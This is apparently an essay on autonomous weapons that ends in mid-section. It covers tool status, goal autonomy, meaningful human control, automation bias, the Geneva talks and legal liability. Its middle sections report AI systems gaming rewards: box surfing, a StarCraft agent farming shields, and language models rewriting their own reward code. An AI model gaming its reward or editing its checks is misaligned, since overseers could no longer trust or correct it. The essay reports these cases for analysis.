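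Makers can also build refusal into a tool, as they do with a safe that won't open without the right code. A drone that broke off its attack when it saw a red cross would likewise be following its makers' rule, whereas a colonel who won't bomb a hospital may be defying everyone who gave her orders. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which concerns programs that probe computer networks by attacking them, asks whether such programs have the freedom that moral responsibility requires, given that they select targets independently. This independence is weak evidence of freedom, since the Harpy has been picking out radars since the 1990s.

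The terrorised child still has interests, so he isn't a mere tool even though he can no longer refuse. A quadcopter that flies home on a low battery is following a rule that protects its owner's money, even if it looks a little like a hungry animal. There is no good reason to think the quadcopter itself loses anything when it crashes.

A better first premise would be that a thing is a mere tool if its goal comes from outside, it can't reject that goal for reasons of its own, and it has no interests that its use could harm. No separate condition about understanding is needed, because rejecting a goal for a reason already requires some understanding of it. The mine and the chess program meet these conditions, while the colonel, the slave, the child and the dog don't. The drones known so far seem to meet them too, if the second premise is true.

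### Freedom over means and freedom over goals

In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (1995) distinguished two senses of "autonomous". Executive autonomy is freedom in how to carry out a task, and motivational autonomy is control over one's own goals.

In a later commentary, which Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012) published in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, he described a system with goal autonomy as one guided by its own motives, unlike a system that executes orders and has some freedom only over the timing and the means. He also insisted that autonomy is always from somebody and with respect to something. By the Ukrainian account, the Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia was autonomous from its operators in choosing a propane tank but not in choosing the gas station.

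Castelfranchi thought that an agent in control of its goals takes on another's goal only when doing so serves its own interests. A colonel may obey because she wants her country to survive or wants a promotion, and a slave may obey to avoid a beating. Anyone who wants to change their aims has to persuade, pay or threaten them, whereas a commander can make a drone photograph the rail yard instead of the bridge by changing a number.

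A machine can gain a great deal of executive autonomy without gaining any motivational autonomy. Wood and colleagues use the term "full mission autonomy" for a system that receives a broad goal and develops its own plan of attack. The main candidates are aircraft meant to accompany piloted fighters. Wood and colleagues cite a test in which software from the German company Helsing took control of a Gripen fighter and flew it in simulated combat against a piloted one, with a person on board to supervise. The software had learned from virtual air battles, but people had decided whom it would fight and why.

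By Immanuel Kant's stricter standard, a person is autonomous only when they act on a law that they give themselves and could will for everybody. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly distinguishes beings that can prescribe the laws governing their actions from automata that follow programming from outside.

Autonomy in Kant's sense requires more than having one's own motives. A mercenary who fights for whoever pays best has goal autonomy in Castelfranchi's sense, but he isn't autonomous in Kant's sense because his desire for money governs him. A colonel who won't shoot prisoners because she could not accept a rule that allowed it is autonomous in Kant's sense, even though her superiors set nearly all her goals.

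*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) takes from Kant the idea that responsibility requires actions that circumstances haven't determined in advance, which rules out any deterministic machine. But being undetermined isn't enough, because a drone that chose between two tankers truly at random would be no closer to giving itself a law. More simply, drones fail Kant's test because no drone is known to be able to consider whether it should accept the rules it follows.

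### Hide-and-seek

One experiment shows how much software can change its methods while its objective stays the same. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Players could push the ramps and boxes or lock them in place. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40 percent of each game.

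After that, every hider received +1 when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Players lost 10 points for straying too far from the arena, and nobody earned anything for touching a box or a ramp.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters from boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. After another 10 million, the hiders learned to drag the ramps away and lock them before hiding.

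The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total, seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulation let a player push itself along even when it was off the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that it hadn't known its simulated world allowed some of these strategies. Quanta Magazine reports that the programmers had predicted the chasing and the forts but not the box surfing.

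The scoring rule stayed the same from the first clumsy chase to box surfing. Each team learned to counter the other's methods, which is a simple kind of strategy, without acquiring a new goal. But it would be generous to say that a seeker *chose* box surfing, because no player is known to have worked the trick out during a game. It emerged from training over hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues think this small world probably has no further stages, so the experiment can't show what would happen in a more open one.

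### When the score and the goal diverge

Box surfing helped the seekers find the hiders, which was what the score measured. The second premise is harder to defend when a high score no longer produces what people wanted.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns points for covering users and collects them by hovering nearby while its battery runs dangerously low. It also reports a formal definition: a reward function is "hackable" if optimising it can reduce the true reward. In symbols, let *S* be the software's score and *G* the value of the result to the people who built it. The function is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, *A* and *B*, such that

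*S(B)* > *S(A)* but *G(B)* < *G(A)*.

Software for the war game StarCraft II did something similar. Its designers rewarded it for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the software would leave these units alive, wait for their shields to recover and then damage them again. After the designers closed this loophole, the software found a way to break the simulator.

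The same thing could happen on the road to Selin. Suppose a swarm earns 10 points each time it puts a fuel tanker out of action, and six tankers use the road. If the drones destroy all six on the first night, they earn 60 points and the deliveries stop. If they only shoot out the tyres, the invader can repair the tankers by morning. Disabling all six this way on five consecutive nights earns 6 × 5 × 10 = 300 points, but the tankers make 24 deliveries on the four days in between.

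Software that found the second plan would help to keep the invader supplied. Neither the cabinet nor the engineers wanted that. The software didn't set itself that goal either, because it never weighed that outcome against holding Selin. Like the bats, it serves an end other than the one it pursues, but here nobody chose that end. Whether anyone is to blame for the outcome is a separate question.

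No combat drone has been publicly reported doing this, but there is recent evidence about the language models that might one day plan for drones. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models in eight environments where they could score well by doing something undesired. All of them sometimes did, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least. In four pairs of open models, training in step-by-step reasoning raised the rate by 32 to 170 percent. If that pattern holds more widely, some of the training that makes a planner more capable may also make it more likely to exploit its instructions.

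*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more cautious, calling the evidence for such behaviour weak but consistently positive and questioning whether tests show what models would do in natural conditions. One experiment it reviews bears directly on whether a machine can replace its goal. Models trained on tasks with more and more loopholes went on to rewrite the code that calculated their reward, without being trained to do so. They did this less than one percent of the time, but further training didn't eliminate the behaviour.

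The models that rewrote their reward code resemble a clerk who is paid for each completed form and forges the count. The clerk has stopped doing what the employer wanted but is still after the money. The models likewise discarded the task people had set but still produced a high score, which falls well short of considering several goals and adopting one. However, a system that can edit its own reward can stop pursuing the goal it was meant to serve, so the words "cannot replace" in the second premise can't be taken for granted.

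The premises can't be settled by definition either. Lundgren and Wood define an autonomous system as one that furthers a goal "set by a human deployer", which would automatically make the second premise true of every autonomous system. They also hold that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a morally relevant sense. Still, they want detailed definitions to state whether a weapon can modify its own goals. They argue that a weapon that could rewrite its programming in the field would be almost impossible to test properly and therefore probably illegal to use.

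### How much of the argument survives

The second premise is true of the source of a drone's instructions, since people gave every known drone its task and no known drone has replaced that task with a goal of its own. It is not reliably true of the outcome that a drone's behaviour promotes. With the stricter first premise, it follows that the drones known today are tools, although a drone with a badly chosen score can work against its owner.

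A system that can choose its own strategy therefore can't necessarily set its own goal. AlphaGo and the hide-and-seek players found methods that surprised experts, but they didn't change what counted as winning.

The difference is harder to maintain when people state the goal vaguely. Dharna and colleagues mention that game-playing software discovered the strategy of abandoning its entire home territory in Diplomacy. That is a legitimate way to win a board game in which captured territory counts as much as home. But if the cabinet tells a planner only to "keep the people of Selin safe", the planner might evacuate them and give up the port, whereas a colonel with the same order would probably ask first. The planner would still be pursuing the cabinet's goal, but it would have decided what the goal means, and the cabinet may not have realised it was delegating that decision.

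## What human control of a swarm requires

A drone can be a tool without being under anyone's control, as with a swarm that shot out tyres to earn points. Governments mostly agree that people should keep control of force, but they disagree about what this requires. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while the Red Cross and many governments want "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose a third standard because they think direct control cancels the advantages of autonomous machines.

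### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, in which the Department of Defense (2023) requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise such judgment over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the judgment may concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person doesn't have to steer the weapon or approve each strike, so an officer who decides to send a swarm down one road for two hours could meet the standard without seeing any of its targets.

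The word "appropriate" is vague on purpose. Just Security recounts that American officials told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the setting. They have a point, since a warship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond and mostly empty sea around it, while an officer sending drones into a town has hours to plan and thousands of civilians to consider. But Human Rights Watch objects that the directive leaves the appropriate level unclear, and an army that sets its own level can call almost anything appropriate.

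Other parts of the directive are more definite. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Three senior officials must approve the weapons covered by this review before development, and three must do so again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

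The primer adds that American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to several news reports. According to Just Security, the directive doesn't currently authorise any offensive autonomous weapons. Both claims can be true if no such weapon has yet passed the review.

The directive may be about to change. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 3 September deadline for updating it. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, though it may have issued one privately, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned the defence secretary that a hasty rewrite might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

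The memorandum also says that military AI must be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor and correct it. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its radio link. A strict reading of the definition would therefore rule out the drones that armies most want for use under jamming. The Pentagon will probably not read it that way, because the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI.

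Congress may define the standard itself. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft law that a Senate committee finished in June. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticizes the bill for still not detailing what human judgment would look like. The criticism is fair, because the requirements mostly concern equipment, and an operator could have all of that equipment but too little time to think. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

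### Two conditions for meaningful control

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013, but it still has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues find four elements that recur in proposals for such control. Operators need training and clear information, they need a way to intervene and enough time to use it, the weapon must be predictable, and people must be accountable for it from design to disposal.

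The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines.

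- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If there were a good reason to hold fire, it would hold fire.
- **Tracing:** what the system does leads back to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly blame them for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to pilot the drones manually. A system could even meet them better with less human intervention, if the software detected a reason to hold fire that a tired pilot would miss.

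Suppose a drone finds a truck on the road outside Selin, the invented port, sends back a clear picture and circles for a minute while an officer decides. If a bus has stopped beside the truck, she refuses and the drone moves on, so the system tracks her reasons. If she also knows how far the explosion would reach, a strike she approves traces back to her. Her approval would mean much less if the screen showed only a box labelled "tanker", because she would be approving the software's guess, and the bus would be safe only if the software had noticed it.

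Now suppose she orders the drones to attack any fuel tanker on fifteen kilometres of road between two and four in the morning, and jamming cuts the link just after launch. Tracing still works if she knew what the software identifies as a tanker and who else was likely to be on the road. Tracking covers only the reasons she and the engineers anticipated. The drones won't attack a bus and will stop at four, but they won't respond to a ceasefire at three or to villagers who have started carrying drinking water in an old fuel tanker. How much control she has depends on how likely such surprises are on that road in those two hours.

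### Three seconds per decision

Requiring an operator to approve every strike may not be safer than losing the link. If twenty drones each send one operator a request once a minute, she has an average of 60 ÷ 20 = 3 seconds for each decision. If the requests arrive at random, about 63 percent of them come less than three seconds after the previous one.

Suppose she needs fifteen seconds to judge a picture properly. She can then handle four of the twenty requests that arrive each minute. If the drones hold fire until she answers, she keeps control, but only a fifth of the requests get an answer. If they strike unless she objects, up to sixteen attacks a minute go ahead without anyone examining them. To have a person judge every request, the army would need five operators, or drones that each ask only once every five minutes.

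If she instead glances at each picture and presses "yes", tracking fails, because she would probably press it even if the picture showed a bus. Tracing is doubtful too, since she may understand the software perfectly but have no chance to use that knowledge. The outcome might instead trace back to whoever put one person in charge of twenty drones. By these two conditions, a swarm with a human in the loop can be under less human control than one that has lost contact with its operator but was sent to a road only soldiers use.

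### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

The operator is useful only if she sometimes overrules the software when it is wrong. Experiments suggest that people often don't, even when they have more than three seconds to decide.

For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. On six occasions the aid failed to report a problem that the gauges showed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of these problems, and students with it to 59 percent. On six other occasions the aid recommended the wrong action, and students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

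In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how a robot's advice affects people's decisions about whether to kill. In two experiments with more than 500 people, participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to remember which kind an unmarked image was and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave advice, and they could change their minds. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decisions in roughly three-fifths to two-thirds of cases, although its advice was random.

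If a person who is right 70 percent of the time yields to random advice in two-thirds of disagreements, their accuracy falls to about 57 percent.

These results don't transfer directly to soldiers because the participants were not trained operators, nobody could really die, and real targeting software is much better than random. Following good software is often sensible, particularly for an operator who has had only three seconds to look. But if the operator always follows it, the outcome is the same as if the software had acted alone.

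Training probably helps, though it cannot lengthen the three seconds. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 people in nine countries identify aircraft with and without advice for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to defer to the advice too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

### Limits set before launch

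An army can avoid rushed approvals by making the important decisions earlier. It can decide which areas and kinds of target the drones may attack, how many times and for how long.

| Limit | What it secures | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Keeps the drones away from places with many civilians | Jammed satellite navigation, which may leave a drone unsure where it is |
| Duration | Ends the attack before the situation has changed much | Civilians who arrive in the first minute |
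| Target type | Excludes whole classes, such as people or cars | Recognition errors, decoys, and civilian use of military-looking vehicles |
| Number of strikes | Caps the total damage | Drones that lose contact and cannot keep a common count |

These limits reduce harm to civilians in different ways. The recognition software in the earlier example flagged 9 military trucks and about 10 civilian ones on a busy city road. A cap of four strikes would reduce the expected number of civilian trucks hit from about ten to about two, but about half the strikes would still hit them. Restricting the same drones to the dirt track that only soldiers use would reduce the expected number to zero.

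Shortening the attack also helps, because civilians are less likely to arrive during it. If a civilian car comes down a quiet road every twenty minutes on average, at random times, the chance that none comes is about 61 percent over ten minutes and about 0.25 percent over two hours. An officer's check that the road is empty is therefore useful for a ten-minute attack but of very little use for a two-hour one.

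Counting strikes is harder for a swarm than for a single drone. If a swarm of eight drones is limited to four strikes in total and jamming splits it into two groups of four, each group may act as if all four strikes remain, and the swarm may strike eight times. Engineers can prevent this by giving four of the drones one strike each before launch. But if one of those drones is shot down on the way, no other drone can use its strike, so the swarm loses some of the flexibility that made it worth building.

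A time limit is more dependable than an area limit because jamming doesn't stop a clock, and an empty battery ends the attack whatever the software does. But no limit on area, time, type or number lets a drone respond to a ceasefire order that doesn't reach it. The army could program its drones to break off whenever they lose the link, but then the enemy could stop every attack with a jammer. When drones attack out of contact, the army has to control them mostly by choosing a place and time where a good reason to stop is unlikely to arise.

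### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose that commanders treat capable machines somewhat like junior officers. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a superior explains the purpose of a mission and its limits, and the subordinate works out how to do it. Under meaningful human command, a machine would likewise receive a commander's intent and act on its own within it. It could also divide the mission and delegate the parts to other machines, which is an obvious way to run a swarm.

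They have a strong argument against constant supervision. An enemy will try to cut the communication link, and requiring a person to approve every step sacrifices the speed the army bought the machine for. Their alternative is less convincing when a limit conflicts with the mission, as their own example shows.

In a fictional story by Hepworth and colleagues, an unarmed robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour on its own authority. The commander approves when contact returns, and Hepworth and colleagues count the episode as a success for mission command.

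This is a reasonable way to run an ambulance, since waiting might kill the patient. An armed swarm that behaved like this might search beyond the agreed road or attack a fifth truck, on the assumption that its commander would have wanted it to. The 2023 directive instead requires a weapon that can't stay within its commander's time and area limits to break off or seek human input. A commander of armed machines would need to make a distinction that the ambulance story doesn't, between limits the machines may relax to complete a mission and limits they must keep even if the mission fails.

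Hepworth and colleagues concede that the mutual trust between officers doesn't carry over to machines. They also imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following one sergeant. Soldiers take this for affection, but the vehicle is following a familiar beacon because of a quirk in its reward function. A commander who made the same mistake about an armed drone would expect it to act loyally when it would do something else, and the tracing condition would fail. Human command is compatible with meaningful control if the commander understands the machine and sets firm limits, but then it isn't much of an alternative to meaningful control.

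### What armies and governments accept now

American allies use similar words without settling the disagreement. The Cove, a professional education site of the Australian Army, quotes a British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle that calls for appropriate judgment and clear human responsibility. In its wider framework, Britain also promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". An officer could satisfy all of these by setting careful limits before launch, or claim to satisfy them by giving three-second approvals.

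Ukraine bars drones from finishing an attack on people by themselves. This rule is narrower but easier to check, though the government may relax it. As described, it restricts the type of target, so it may still allow drones to choose which tanks to attack.

Russia has argued in international talks that people should keep control of such weapons but that each state should decide how. Neither its later V2Us nor the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia carried equipment for communicating with an operator, so any human control over them must have come from decisions made before launch.

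Since 2021, the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't adequately predict. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on target type, area, duration and scale. In November 2026 it renewed its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control, according to the legal news service Jurist. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, wants similar bans. A ban on targeting people would remove many of the hardest cases, such as recognising surrender, but it would not have protected anyone near the gas station in Zaporizhzhia if the drone was aimed at a propane tank.

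### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and an expert group has worked on the subject since 2017. Hepworth and colleagues note that the group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase combines "judgement", the word the United States uses, with "control", the word preferred by supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. It does not specify how much of either a given context requires.

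The group's last meeting before the review conference was in September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that agreement was uncertain. The group did adopt a report, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls heavily watered down. Løvold favours a treaty, so his description is partisan, but his account of the conference that followed is detailed.

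The conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms and has long argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and harm fewer civilians. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

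Those positions are less opposed on substance than they look. Existing law does apply to autonomous weapons, and better targeting could save lives, but neither point establishes how long an operator needs to judge a strike or how wide an area a commander may hand over to software. States that want a treaty could use it to settle both questions.

At first, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. Løvold says that by Friday night "protocol" had been replaced with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m., the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and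 restrictions" had been removed.

The states adopted the weaker version on 21 November. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). It is a small step because the talks now have a text to produce, but Russia and the United States can still stop that text from becoming law.

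The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, and 130 worldwide that support them. Its director told Edwards that only about a dozen are opposed. The opponents include states that build and use the most advanced drones. Løvold wants the majority to negotiate rules elsewhere, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Those rules could be stricter, but Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban and would probably stay out of this agreement too.

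### The understanding between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China may have reached their own understanding. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

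"Involved" is a much weaker word than "control". It covers both an operator who approves a strike every three seconds and an officer who draws a box on a map and then loses contact. Without a text, it is unclear whether the understanding applies to drones that select targets or only to commanders' decisions, and neither government can hold the other to a fixed promise.

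## Who is legally responsible for what a swarm does

Standards of human control apply before and during an attack. If the attack kills the wrong people, someone may also face a criminal trial or have to pay compensation afterwards. States agreed in Geneva in 2019 that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and Boulanin and Bo (2023), in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems*, ask how that principle would work in practice. Under international law, four parties could be responsible: the state that used the weapon, the person who ordered or launched the attack, that person's superior, and the maker. The legal test differs for each, so a state could be liable for deaths even if no court could convict anyone for them.

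### The rules an attack must follow

Some civilian deaths in war are lawful, so a claim or prosecution must identify a rule that was broken. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds both Russia and Ukraine.

- **Distinction:** attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If attackers are unsure about an object that normally serves civilians, they must treat it as civilian.
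- **Proportionality:** attackers may not launch an attack if they should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precaution:** planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low.

These rules depend heavily on what people knew or should have found out before the attack. A strike on an ammunition truck that kills a passer-by nobody could have seen may be lawful, while one aimed at a bus full of civilians is unlawful even if it misses.

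When a state develops or acquires a new weapon, Article 36 of the Protocol also requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

### What a court would need to know about the gas station

Nobody has made public all the facts needed to apply these rules to the drone that killed three people near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

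The most important question is whether the station was a lawful target. A station can be a military objective if it fuels army trucks, but not if it serves only commuters. A month before the strike, ACLED's *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) counted attacks on at least 14 petrol stations in Ukraine's front-line regions in a single week. ACLED, which records violent events in conflicts, found that the attackers mostly aimed at the liquefied gas units, the part of a station most likely to explode. It concluded that they wanted to deprive civilians of fuel rather than gain a military advantage. This makes it more likely that the Zaporizhzhia station was a civilian target too. But soldiers near the front drive ordinary cars and may fill them at civilian stations, so a court would need Russia's intelligence on this station.

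It would also need to know what the operators expected. They reportedly programmed the drone to fly to the station, and it struck in the afternoon. prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* reported that the strike injured nine people, including an eight-year-old boy, and damaged cars nearby. The operators could easily have foreseen that customers would be there at that hour, but their orders would show whether they had considered them.

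The results of earlier tests could matter just as much. Meduza reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city since May. Two months of flights should have shown someone how often the drones hit buildings or failed to explode. Ukrainian experts also found terrain images the drone could use to stay on course. A court would want to know how old those images were and whether they showed the building the drone hit.

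### The state

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, codified the rules on state responsibility in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles aren't a treaty, but most lawyers think they largely reflect customary law. A state is responsible for an act or omission that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. What soldiers do in their official capacity is attributable to their state, even if they exceed their orders.

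A claim against a state doesn't have to identify the operator. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out that a state answers for any breach of the laws of war, while criminal liability covers only serious ones. A state also answers for failing to do what those laws require, such as supervising its forces.

If the gas station was civilian, Russia broke the rule of distinction by attacking it, and the drone's crash into a building does not excuse the attack. If the station was a lawful target, whether Russia broke the law would depend on proportionality and precaution. Only a considerable military advantage could justify setting off a propane tank in a city in the afternoon. Russia would also have to explain why it used a drone that was still being tested and could not be called back.

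Boulanin and colleagues identify two ways a state might try to escape responsibility. It could call the crash an unforeseeable accident and deny any breach. Or it could admit a breach and plead *force majeure*, meaning an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. That plea fails if the state assumed the risk of the event. A state that sends experimental drones into a city has arguably assumed the risk that one will hit a building, and such a crash is hardly unforeseeable.

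Russia also had to review the new version of the drone under article 36. If it didn't, that was a separate breach, whatever happened at the gas station. No public evidence shows whether it did the review.

Finding a court is difficult. The International Court of Justice needs some form of consent from both states, and the European Court of Human Rights can't hear complaints about Russian acts after 16 September 2022, because Russia is no longer a party to its convention. Ukrainians can file claims with a Register of Damage that the Council of Europe set up in 2023, but the register itself doesn't pay compensation.

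### The person who orders or launches the attack

Criminal law requires a guilty state of mind as well as a broken rule. Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (2026) that the Zaporizhzhia deaths show why this test no longer works. The operators chose propane tanks as a category of target, but nobody chose the three victims, so it is unclear who, if anyone, intended their deaths.

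That would be a serious obstacle if the charge were murder. But intentionally directing an attack against a civilian object is also a war crime, and this charge fits the known facts better. Prosecutors would have to prove that the operators meant to attack the gas station and knew the facts that made it civilian. They wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to kill the victims, or that the drone reached the tank. If the Ukrainian account is right, the operators did mean to attack the station, so the case would depend much more on what they knew about it than on what the software did.

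The ICC has already used this charge against more senior people. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for four Russians, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network.

If the operators honestly believed that the station supplied the army, prosecutors would have to charge them instead with causing excessive civilian harm. That charge would be much harder to prove, because prosecutors would need to show that the operators knew the harm would be clearly excessive.

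### Strikes that nobody observes

The military law scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons don't free commanders from liability. Whoever decides to deploy such a weapon remains responsible for taking precautions and using it lawfully, even if the weapon selects its target hours later.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that this fails when a drone flies behind enemy lines without contact. People can then be held responsible only for the choices they made before launch, and nobody can check afterwards what the drone saw. International criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the system kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching.

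A court can ask why an artillery crew fired at particular coordinates even if the crew never saw the village it shelled. It can also ask an officer why she chose a particular road, hour and target profile for her drones. Schmitt is right about any danger that was apparent when the officer made those choices. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right about a narrower case. If the road was empty of civilians, the software had passed its tests, and a drone attacked an ambulance for reasons nobody can reconstruct, Article 30 would not make the attack a crime.

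Many real cases would fall between these, with a commander who knew the software made mistakes and launched anyway. In the earlier example of a busy city road, recognition software flagged 9 military trucks and about 10 civilian ones. If a single drone picked one flagged truck at random, the chance of hitting a civilian truck would be 10 ÷ 19, or about 53 percent. A commander who knew those numbers would have known that the drone could well hit a civilian truck, but not that it would.

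If a swarm struck five different trucks, the chance that all five were military would be only

(9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15) ≈ 1 percent.

She would then be about 99 percent certain of hitting at least one civilian truck. A court could find that she knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events, even though nobody could have predicted which truck. A larger swarm can therefore make a commander's knowledge easier to prove, if prosecutors can show she had seen the numbers.

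### What recklessness would change

If recklessness were enough, prosecutors could also convict the commander who sent the single drone. They would have to show that she knew of a substantial risk of hitting civilians and took it without justification, but not that she was almost certain she would hit them.

International courts have disagreed about this. According to the Case Matrix Network, which collects legal material on war crimes, trial judges at the now-closed tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for killing but not gross negligence. In 2003 the tribunal also held, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that a reckless attack on civilians could count as a wilful one.

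The ICC started out close to the same position. In 2007, its pre-trial judges ruled in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga that article 30 of the Rome Statute covered *dolus eventualis* (Badar, *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, 2009). This is a civil-law concept close to recklessness, in which someone foresees a possible result and accepts it. A year later, the same chamber avoided relying on the concept in the case of another Congolese commander, Germain Katanga. In the 2014 Katanga judgment, the trial judges held that awareness of "a mere likelihood or possibility" was not enough, in a passage the Case Matrix Network reproduces. A commander who only foresaw that civilians might die and accepted that risk would therefore probably not be convicted at the ICC unless the specific crime had a lower standard.

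Ukrainian courts might be more open to such a case. Ukraine's criminal code recognises indirect intent, which covers people who foresee a harmful result and consciously allow it without wanting it. Judges would still have to decide whether indirect intent is enough for the war crime charged.

Boulanin and colleagues report an argument that a narrow reading of "wilful" gives users of autonomous weapons more room to take risks, and that a broader reading would deter them from doing so. The argument is persuasive when a weapon's maker knows its error rate. An officer who can read that a drone misidentifies one truck in fifty should have to explain why she accepted that rate on a city street.

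### The superior

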